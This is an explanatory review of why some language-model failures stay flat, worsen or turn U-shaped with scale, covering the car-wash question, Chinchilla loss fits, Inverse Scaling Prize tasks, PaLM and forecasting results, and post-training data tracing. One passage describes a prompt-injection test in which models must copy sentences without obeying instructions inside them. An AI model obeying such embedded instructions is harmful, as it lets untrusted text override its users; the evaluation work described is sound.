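# What scale-invariant failures reveal about data and capability in language models

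## Background: model size, training data and the shape of a failure

Larger language models generally make fewer mistakes, but some mistakes are about as common in large models as in small ones. Researchers call the trend in these failures flat, or scale-invariant, and disagree about what it reveals.

One example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026, about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six phrasings of the question, with the distance set to 100 metres, on four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of downloadable models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the words "walk" and "drive" instead of having it write out an answer. The models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters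 all gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings.

An eightfold increase in size brought no improvement on this question, but that result doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps the training texts pair short distances with walking so consistently that models of every size learned the pairing. Requiring a one-word answer could also cause the failure, since it leaves a model no room to work anything out. Or models of this kind may be unable to apply an unstated condition when making a choice. Six phrasings of a single question may also be too little evidence to support a conclusion.

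### Size, data and compute

A model's size, or parameter count, is the number of weights it has, which are the values that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example conversations, human ratings and similar signals.

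"Scale" can refer to a model's parameter count, the number of tokens it was trained on, or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A standard approximation for compute is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A model a tenth the size trained on ten times as much text would take the same compute, so it matters which measure of scale results are plotted against. In *Inverse Scaling*, the report on a public contest for tasks that larger models do worse on, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) plotted results against compute, which they considered the better guide to performance. They warned that such plots can mislead when they compare models from different developers, who choose different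 ratios of size to data.

Researchers usually address this problem by comparing models within a family, which is a set of models released in several sizes under one name, usually with much the same data, architecture and training recipe. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat an action right after being shown that it failed, bases its claim about size on within-family comparisons because models of similar size from different families gave very different results.

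Even within a model family, the amount of training data may grow with model size. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) used one family where it does and one where it doesn't. The Cerebras-GPT models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got over a hundred times as much text as the smallest. Every Pythia model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. If a failure fades as Cerebras-GPT models grow, the extra text may be the reason, but the amount of text can't explain a failure that fades as Pythia models grow.

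Real model families often resemble Cerebras-GPT, partly because of influential advice from 2022 to double the training tokens whenever model size doubles. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run.

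### The Chinchilla formula

The advice came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. It carries the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they went on to build:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. $A/N^{a}$ is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{b}$ is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

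The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that these constants fitted them poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their fit gives $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted a third set to a different body of web text, with both exponents near 0.353. The first two sets of constants give the following results for 1.4 trillion training tokens.

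| Parameters | Size term, 2022 constants | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.18 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 70 billion | 0.08 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 0.04 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

The two fits give nearly the same floor in the last row but divide it differently. The data term is 0.16 with the 2022 constants and 0.08 with the 2024 ones, whose higher value of $E$ makes up the difference. So even for plain training loss, how much is attributed to limited data and how much to the unpredictability of text depends heavily on the fit. The row for 700 billion parameters is also a long extrapolation from models of 16 billion or less, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they reach beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

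### From "flat in size" to "caused by data"

As $N$ grows, the size term in the formula shrinks towards zero, leaving only $E$, a property of the text, and $B/D^{b}$, which depends on how much of the text the model saw. It is therefore easy to conclude that any failure a bigger model doesn't fix must come from the data.

An ideal predictor of text reproduces the habits of the texts it was trained on, including the bad ones. If people who write about hundred-metre trips nearly always recommend walking, a perfect predictor of their writing will too, and extra parameters will only make it more faithful to them. There is some experimental support for this. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved training states of various models to find what determines a model's loss on test questions once its loss on general text is known. Changing the pretraining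 data shifted the relation between the two losses a great deal, while changing the model's size hardly affected it. The result concerns losses averaged over whole tests, though, and a particular failure can follow a different pattern from the average.

The formula has the same limitation because it describes average loss over the training distribution. The few tokens about errands and cars could become harder to predict without visibly changing that average. The argument also relies on a limit that real comparisons don't come near. By the 2022 constants, the size term falls by half between 4 and 32 billion parameters. If the car-wash failure followed average loss, it should have lessened over that range. It didn't, so the loss that remains in the formula at that limit doesn't explain why the failure persists.

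The meaning of "data" also changes. $D$ is the number of tokens, whereas the claim that the training data is at fault is about what those tokens contain. Ten times more text of the same kind would shrink $B/D^{b}$ but leave the walking habit unchanged.

A model's loss can improve without raising its multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model gives the correct answer, "drive", twice the probability that a smaller one did, but also doubles the probability of "walk". Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but its score is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75). When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total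 probability of the available options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and accuracy tracked compute even more loosely.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula of this form directly to the task errors of 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images and have language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The fit is good, but the second variable is the number of tokens a model receives from the image when someone asks the question. The formula has no term for training data, so a high floor in the fit doesn't show that the training data are the cause.

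### Four shapes

A plot of performance against parameter count can take four basic shapes:

- Improving: the failure rate falls as models get larger.
- Inverse: performance gets worse as models get larger.
- U-shaped: performance first falls and then rises.
- Flat: the failure rate changes by less than a stated margin across the sizes tested.

A single model family can show several of these patterns at once. *ARBOR* (2026) tracked reasoning errors in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions. Most forms of repetition became rarer with size. The rates of dropping a line of thought and of settling on an answer too early each stayed about the same, while abandoning subgoals became more frequent from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Inverse trends also persist in recent models. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports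 them for particular question types in four vision-language families.

Irregular trends are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. They also show that a flat trend can be an accident of which models are compared. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a set with a wider range of losses did show one.

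Mixing model families can hide the effect of size on accuracy in a similar way. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 models of 1 to 76 billion parameters on whether a quantity stays the same when objects are moved or reshaped. On questions where the quantity does stay the same, size accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. But models from different developers also differ in their training data, which could obscure a real trend within each family.

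The car-wash result is less flat than it first looks. Zero out of six is weak evidence about a rate, because if the phrasings were independent draws, a model with a true success rate of nearly 40% would still miss all six about one time in twenty. The underlying probabilities also varied a lot between model sizes. On average, the 4-billion-parameter model favoured "walk" by odds of about a million to one and the 8-billion model by about a hundred to one, while the 14-billion model went most of the way back to the 4-billion model's odds. When Li and colleagues let models answer freely on a wider set of problems of the same type, the 14-billion model was right 42.8% of the time and the 32-billion model 54.4%. Whether that counts as flat depends on the margin allowed, so a claim of flatness needs to state one.

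Results from a second family, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, are mixed. The 20-billion-parameter model failed all six phrasings of the car-wash problem and the 120-billion-parameter model passed all six, but on the wider set the larger model did worse, scoring 31.7% against 41.7%.

### What counts as a cause

Terms like "data problem" and "limitation" are vague unless we say what would fix the failure. A failure has a data cause if it disappears when the training data change but the model's size doesn't. The car wash failure would have a data cause if an 8-billion-parameter model recommended driving after being retrained on a different mix of texts. A failure has a format cause if it disappears when the prompt or the scoring changes but the weights don't.

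*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) seems to show a failure caused by format. With a set of reasoning instructions as the only prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car-wash question right in 20 trials out of 20. With the same instructions inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in products, the same model got 0 out of 20. But correct answers alone don't show that the failure has disappeared, because a prompt that makes a model say "drive" to everything would also produce them. Li and colleagues therefore paired each problem with a version that lacks the hidden condition, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is fine. On pairs like these, none of the prompts they tried improved the models' ability to tell the two situations apart by more than a few percentage points.

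A capability limit is a failure that remains under every prompt because the model cannot represent or carry out what the task needs. This is the hardest of the three to establish, since researchers can only try some of the possible prompts. All the tested model sizes must also share the limit, or the trend wouldn't be flat.

The training objective, the architecture and the tokenizer are also possible causes, and each needs its own experiments. The training objective is the quantity that training optimizes. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that predicting human text teaches some unwanted behaviour, which later training might undo. The architecture is the model's internal design. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and it can hide information from a model, such as the individual letters of a word. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the architecture or the tokenizer only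 slightly altered the relation between losses. This makes them less likely causes in general but doesn't rule them out in any particular case. All of these tend to be the same for every model in a family, and *CritICL* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis for why failures carry over from small models to large ones.

The categories can also overlap. Either a better prompt or a better training set might fix the same failure, and then both descriptions are correct.

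## What inverse and U-shaped scaling showed

Much of the argument about flat failures draws on evidence about failures that get worse as models grow. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for a task on which larger language models reliably did worse than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the contest, received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 the lowest prize, worth $5,000. They gave no higher prizes, largely because no entry included a strong argument that its failure would cause harm in the real world.

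Entrants had to supply at least 300 questions and plot the results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch tasks that exploited quirks of GPT-3. Training compute ranged from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Crowd workers also answered a sample of questions from each task, because a faulty answer key can produce an inverse trend by itself. If someone swaps "true" and "false" in the key, for example, the most accurate models will score worst. The workers agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

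On ten of the eleven tasks, a model's answer was whichever listed option it gave the highest probability. As in the car-wash test, the models could not write out any reasoning before answering.

### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues grouped the winning tasks by four explanations. They attributed four tasks to strong priors, meaning that what a model learned in pretraining overrides the prompt. In Memo Trap, the prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the start of the quote: "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", but the proverb ends in "fonder", and larger models chose "fonder" more often. Accuracy fell steadily with model size in most model families. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

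In Modus Tollens, models judge whether a conclusion is correct, as in this example: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion is correct, but small models scored near 100% on the task and large ones near 0%. The explanation was unwanted imitation of the training text. People often get this kind of inference wrong, so the text may contain many mistaken examples for a good predictor to copy.

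Those extreme scores may reflect a default answer rather than reasoning, because the correct answer to every question in the set is "yes", as a reader of the contest announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, pointed out. A model that always answers "yes" gets full marks and one that always answers "no" gets none, whether or not it can follow the logic. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also found that accuracy flipped several times during training at every model size, which looks more like a changing default answer than the gradual learning of a human fallacy.

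NeQA takes ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserts "not" after "is", which reverses the right answer. For "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon", the correct answer is "pigeon". The smallest models scored at about chance, while many model families fell below chance beyond about $10^{22}$ training operations. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. The larger models could answer the question without the "not", and they gave that answer to the negated question.

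In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt shows ten bets, each with a correct verdict on whether taking it was the right decision. In all ten, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones happen to lose. The model must then judge a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, which the player wins. Its expected value is $0.06 \times 5 - 0.94 \times 50 = -46.7$ dollars, so taking it was a mistake. Larger models tended to label it the right decision because the player came out ahead. The proposed cause is that the examples, though all correct, suggest judging a bet by its outcome.

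Explaining a failure by strong priors or unwanted imitation attributes it to the training text and to an objective that rewards models for reproducing that text. Misleading examples are a fault of the prompt. Distractor tasks are harder to classify because the explanation is partly about capability. The prompt makes the mistake more likely, but the model must also be good enough for the easy task and not yet good enough for the hard one.

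All these assignments were hypotheses. McKenzie and colleagues tested existing models without retraining any on different text, which would be needed to establish that the data was the cause. They noted that Memo Trap showed much the same trend in every model family and inferred that the choice of training corpus matters little. The training data could still be the cause, since any large collection of web text will contain the proverb.

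The sorting wasn't stable. In Redefine, another winning task, the model must redefine π as 462 and then give the first digit of π. The announcement gives it as an example of a hard task with a misleading easier one inside it, while the later paper lists it under strong priors. Both descriptions fit, because recalling the usual value of π is an easier task and also a memorized habit.

Wording also affected performance on at least one task, Prompt Injection, where the organizers attributed the failures to strong priors. In this task, the model must repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any instructions they contain. A reader of the announcement reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did this correctly if the last sentence began with a lower-case letter, as the examples did, or if the instruction said "inputs" instead of "sentences". This was an informal check of one model, but if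 such small changes can correct the failure, a strong prior can't be the whole explanation.

It's also unclear whether size is the right variable. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens. On NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and a task about breaking a repeated pattern, models of every size got worse as training went on. Parameter count doesn't change during training, so more training can do the same harm as more parameters. That fits the idea that these failures come with better text prediction, however a model achieves it.

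### PaLM and the upward turn

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model family. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest, and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. With the original prompts and scoring, scaling remained inverse on four tasks and became U-shaped on six, while performance on the other task improved with size throughout.

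The table gives the accuracy of the PaLM models in percent on the ten tasks that use accuracy. The tasks not yet described are these:

- Resisting Correction: repeat a sentence without fixing its typo.
- Sig Figs: round to significant figures, not decimal places.
- Into the Unknown: pick the new fact that would help answer a question.
- Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeated pattern on request.
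- Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after a run of examples that nearly all have the same answer.

The last two columns show the largest model with one solved example added to the prompt, first without and then with written reasoning.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, one example | 540B, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
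| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 99.9 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 72.8 | 43.1 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
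| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

The first six tasks are the U-shaped ones, but the largest model outscored the smallest on only two of them, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. On NeQA, the largest model scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Wei and colleagues say that the upturn doesn't mean the tasks are solved.

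Labelling a task as inverse or U-shaped is also a matter of judgement. On Prompt Injection, the four models had losses of 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7, from smallest to largest (lower is better). Wei and colleagues count this as inverse, although the largest model did better than the second largest, as on the U-shaped tasks.

The left side of the U also confounds model size with amount of training. The three larger PaLM models each trained on 780 billion tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model, which Wei and colleagues added for this study, trained on only 40 billion. On Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, the entire decline happens between this model and the next model up in size, and performance improves with size across the three larger models.

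Even so, the results are a reason to distrust extrapolated scaling trends. The contest's organizers had seen performance on these tasks worsen across several model families and many orders of magnitude of compute, yet more than half of the trends reversed when one larger family was tested. The few GPT-4 scores that McKenzie and colleagues obtained in 2023 continued the pattern. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown, but it still failed Memo Trap. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are evidence of how trends can turn but a poor guide to how today's models would do.

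### Why a curve might fall and then rise

Wei and colleagues suggest that the distractor task explains all of these curves. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor and give its answer, which is wrong. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. In NeQA, small models would guess, medium-sized models would use the fact that a beagle is a dog but fail to account for the "not", and large models would account for both.

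They call this account speculative, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it. Small models should be guessing, but the smallest PaLM model copied the typo correctly 92.6% of the time on Resisting Correction. It seems that this model could already do the real task, and that larger models did worse because they had become better at spelling. For tasks like this, it is more accurate to describe the decline as a growing habit getting in the way than as a missing ability.

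The account is also hard to disprove unless it predicts where a curve will turn. Wei and colleagues suggest a distractor for each of the eleven tasks, including those that McKenzie and colleagues had blamed on training data. For Memo Trap, the distractor is reciting the proverb, and for Modus Tollens it is giving the most likely answer, including human errors. On this account, performance falls when models haven't yet mastered the real task and rises when they have. If models improve at the distractor and the real task together, the effects could cancel and leave a flat line.

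One could test this explanation by measuring performance on the distractor task alone, for instance by asking the NeQA questions without the "not". Wei and colleagues warn that this test would be imperfect because ability at one task can improve performance on the other as well as interfere with it. For example, a model has to know that beagles are dogs to answer either version.

### The same models with a different prompt

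Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence, because the weights stay the same. Wei and colleagues first added one solved example, drawn at random from the same task, to each question. All four inverse tasks then became U-shaped or flat. On Redefine, accuracy with the original prompt fell from 71.5% to 44.1% as PaLM grew. With one example added, the four models scored 64.8%, 68.2%, 67.1% and 69.1%. So whether the trend on Redefine is inverse or flat depends on the prompt, not on the models alone.

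The choice of example matters as well. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when the example varied from question to question. When Wei and colleagues used one fixed example throughout, it scored 0.2% and the trend was still inverse. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples on other models and found that examples improved most trends but made every model they tested worse at Sig Figs.

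Performance usually improved more when the example included a step-by-step solution and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. On Modus Tollens, all four model sizes scored above 99%, so the trend was flat because there was almost no room left to improve. On NeQA, the largest model's score rose from 40% to 89%.

That last result bears on an earlier forum discussion of the PaLM results. One participant guessed that NeQA wasn't limited by capability, since models of the time surely understood negation fairly well and something else must be keeping them from showing it. Another was willing to bet at even odds that scale would fix the task within two years. The result for the 540-billion-parameter model supports the guess about capability, because the model could handle most of the negated questions but the original prompt didn't bring this out. With the same worked example, however,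 the 8-billion model scored 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Either the original prompt wasn't that model's only obstacle, or the new prompt didn't remove it. The same failure can come from the prompt format in a large model and from something closer to a capability limit in a small one, even when their original scores are similar (40.0% and 46.3% here).

Adding only the phrase "Let's think step by step", with no worked example, rarely helped, and accuracy on Memo Trap fell to 0.3% in the largest model. The scoring method probably explains some of this. To let the models write out their reasoning, Wei and colleagues had to look for an exact answer in the text instead of comparing the probabilities of listed options, and the models sometimes produced only blank lines. Even with a worked example, accuracy on Sig Figs fell from 72.8% to 43.1% in the largest model.

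### Forecasts that get worse with capability

Inverse scaling has also appeared outside the prize's artificial tasks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found it in newer models on a practical problem, forecasting something that is growing faster and faster and may suddenly stop.

In one study, 27 models were shown the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics, as unlabelled numbers, and asked for a range of likely values up to 210 steps ahead. In every simulation, a public-health intervention later brings cases down. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability made worse forecasts. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62, compared with +0.61 in a control with linear growth and the same sort of crash. More capable models detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, so their forecasts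 were further off when growth stopped. This resembles a distractor task in which the easy part is extending the curve and the hard part is allowing for its end.

The scoring rule determined whether the problem was visible. Merrill and colleagues scored a forecast over its whole range:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

$F(z)$ is the probability the forecast gives to an outcome of $z$ or less, $y$ is the actual outcome, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the squared error at every possible threshold, so putting some probability on absurdly high values worsens the score. Many forecasting benchmarks instead score a yes/no question about one threshold. On questions about a simulated strategy game, more capable models did worse when scored on every threshold (a correlation of −0.42 at the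 longest horizon) and better on the yes/no score (+0.45). The sign also reversed when Merrill and colleagues calculated both scores from the same forecasts. The yes/no score misses an error that is still in the forecast, although a failure that disappears under new scoring would normally have a format cause.

The capability index combines the effects of size, data and post-training. To separate some of these, Merrill and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models at 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Larger size and post-training both made forecasts worse on series that crash, and their effects compounded. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion. Two sizes can't establish the shape of a curve, but the results suggest that the trend isn't only a by-product of comparing different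 developers' models.

Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. When the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. For episodes of hyperinflation, the correlation didn't change at all, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. The models had the relevant knowledge in both cases, but the prompt got them to use it only for COVID-19.

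### Vision-language models, question by question

Saxena and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks, which were not designed to produce it. Their October 2026 study tested each of 19 vision-language models, from four families and with about 1 to 241 billion parameters, on 29,386 questions. The benchmarks already divide these questions into subtasks such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles.

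For each subtask and each pair of models in a family, they took the number of questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted the number that only the larger model got right. On a jigsaw subtask with 150 questions, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model got 45 questions right that a 30-billion-parameter model missed, and missed 9 that the larger model got right. The net was 36 questions, or 24 percentage points. They recorded an inverse case wherever the net was at least 5 questions and the subtask had at least 20.

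This gave 375 cases among 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of the comparisons.

Many of the 375 cases could be noise. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller one will have a net lead of 5 or more about 13% of the time by chance. Saxena and colleagues used the same answers to select the cases and to calculate their significance, and they call the p-values exploratory. Tested individually, 133 of the cases are significant at the usual 5% level, but ten thousand comparisons between evenly matched models could produce several hundred such results by chance. The comparisons also overlap, so one weak model can produce many cases.

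The strongest cases are much harder to dismiss. A split of 45 to 9 would occur less than once in a million times if each flip were a coin toss, rare enough to remain significant after correcting for all the comparisons. Thirteen subtasks produced cases in at least three of the four families, and one, which requires reasoning across several views of a scene, did so in all four. Three of the researchers checked a sample of the flips by hand. They judged 84% to be genuine errors by the larger model and attributed the rest to bad or ambiguous answer keys.

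Few of the affected subtasks show a steady decline. In 87% of the 171 combinations of model family and subtask, accuracy both rises and falls as size increases. Saxena and colleagues compare this with the U-shaped trends in text models, but small samples also produce jagged lines. On a subtask about the mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, in order of size. These scores are consistent with a set of only 29 questions, on which a score can easily move by ten points by chance. The final drop is too large to explain this way, but the variation among the middle sizes may be chance.

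Inverse scaling almost disappeared when Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each of the three families with more than two sizes. The smaller model was ahead by the required margin in 9 of 666 comparisons. The fourth family, Molmo 2, has two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller one was ahead by that margin in 20 of 222. The inverse scaling they found is therefore mostly local, meaning that a particular model does worse on a particular skill than a somewhat smaller model in the same family. Models in the same family can also differ in their vision encoders (the component that processes the image), training data and post-training. Some of the larger ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in the jigsaw example uses about 3 billion. Excluding such models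 still left 193 cases.

Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in every case to reason step by step. The median net fell from 8 to 0, and 96 of the 375 cases (26%) still met the threshold. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. Two things make this improvement look bigger than it is, which weakens the evidence that format caused most of the failures. In 251 cases the smaller model became less accurate when it reasoned, which narrowed the gap without any improvement in the larger model. The cases were also the most lopsided results from a large pool, so almost any new measurement would have been less lopsided. The differences between types of question are more informative. With reasoning, only 8% of the cases on the test questions of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems, still met the threshold, compared with 42% on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception.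 This may be because writing out steps does little for a model that has misread the picture.

### Longer reasoning as a different kind of scale

Models of a fixed size can also get worse as they reason for longer. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gema and colleagues, who constructed tasks on which reasoning models lose accuracy as their reasoning gets longer. They also cite a 2025 study by Bae and colleagues, which found that distracting images lower the accuracy of vision-language models without lengthening their reasoning, so longer reasoning can't be the cause there. Reasoning length is a separate variable from parameter count, and Saxena and colleagues switched off the models' built-in thinking modes in their main experiment to keep the two apart. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a model uses the same weights for short and long answers. If it gets a question right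 after a few lines of reasoning and wrong after several pages, it had the ability to answer, and neither a bigger model nor different training data is needed to show that.

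## The case that flat failures come from training data

If a perfect predictor of text would reproduce the bad habits in its training data, scaling up a model shouldn't be enough to remove them.

Tülu 3 is a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Ai2 has published all of its post-training data, so outsiders can look for the source of a habit. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, noticed that Tülu 3 often ends a maths solution with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, 93% of the answers to maths problems with two numbered parts contain that phrase. For questions of a given type $x$, a model's expected loss is

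$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is how often each answer $y$ occurs in the data and $q$ is the probability the model gives it. The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between model and data and is zero only when $q = p$. So the model with the lowest possible loss produces the phrase 93% of the time. Extra parameters can bring a model closer to 93%, but a model that goes below 93% has a higher loss than one that matches it.

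Under this argument, the trend should be flat only if the smallest model tested has already learned the pattern. If only the larger models can learn it, the failure grows with size, which is how McKenzie and colleagues explained the Modus Tollens results. Flat failures caused by training data should therefore mostly involve simple cues, like a stock phrase or a question format, that a small model can detect as well as a large one.

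### Rules that fit the same data

Copying explains failures on questions like those in the training data. On other questions, a model has to extend a rule it has learned, and more than one rule may fit the data.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from English grammar. "Dogs play the cello" fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" fits only the first rule, because the nearest noun, "donkey", is singular. If every training sentence is like the first example, the two rules have the same loss. Using a bigger model or adding more sentences of the same kind doesn't give either rule a lower loss than the other.

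To measure the effect of sentences that favour the subject rule, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained two groups of small models with the GPT-2 design on 50 million tokens of English. The first group's text had no such sentences, while they made up half the sentences in the second group's text. Both groups then trained further on ambiguous English. On test sentences with a distracting noun, the first group preferred the correct verb 56.0% of the time and the second group 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The added evidence helped, but the models were still far from mastering the rule.

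Murray and colleagues argue that post-training data are especially prone to this kind of ambiguity. Developers assemble them from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples demonstrate the behaviour but rarely show when the model should not use it. A model may then tie the behaviour to an incidental feature of the dataset, such as its formatting. They call this "chunky post-training", after the separate chunks of data.

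### Finding a failure and tracing it

Their first tool, SURF, searches for failures using only a model's answers, so it also works on closed commercial models. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large pool of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws up to five attributes for each prompt, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
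2. The model under test answers, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and makes their attributes more likely to be drawn in the next round.

A typical round has 360 prompts, and the search runs for up to 20 rounds. In one of the failures it found, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the equation incorrect and giving 5+8=13 as the correct answer.

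A search like this finds the worst cases it can, so we can't use its success rate to estimate how often ordinary users meet the failure. The failures were repeatable, though. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Average failure rates stayed in the tens of percent for nearly every type of failure.

The second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a failure. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every answer, and TURF groups similar question descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a bad answer, TURF identifies the feature that makes it bad and retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions from the training data. It then counts the kinds of question those answers were responding to. The suspected trigger is the feature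 of the failing question that appears most often in that count.

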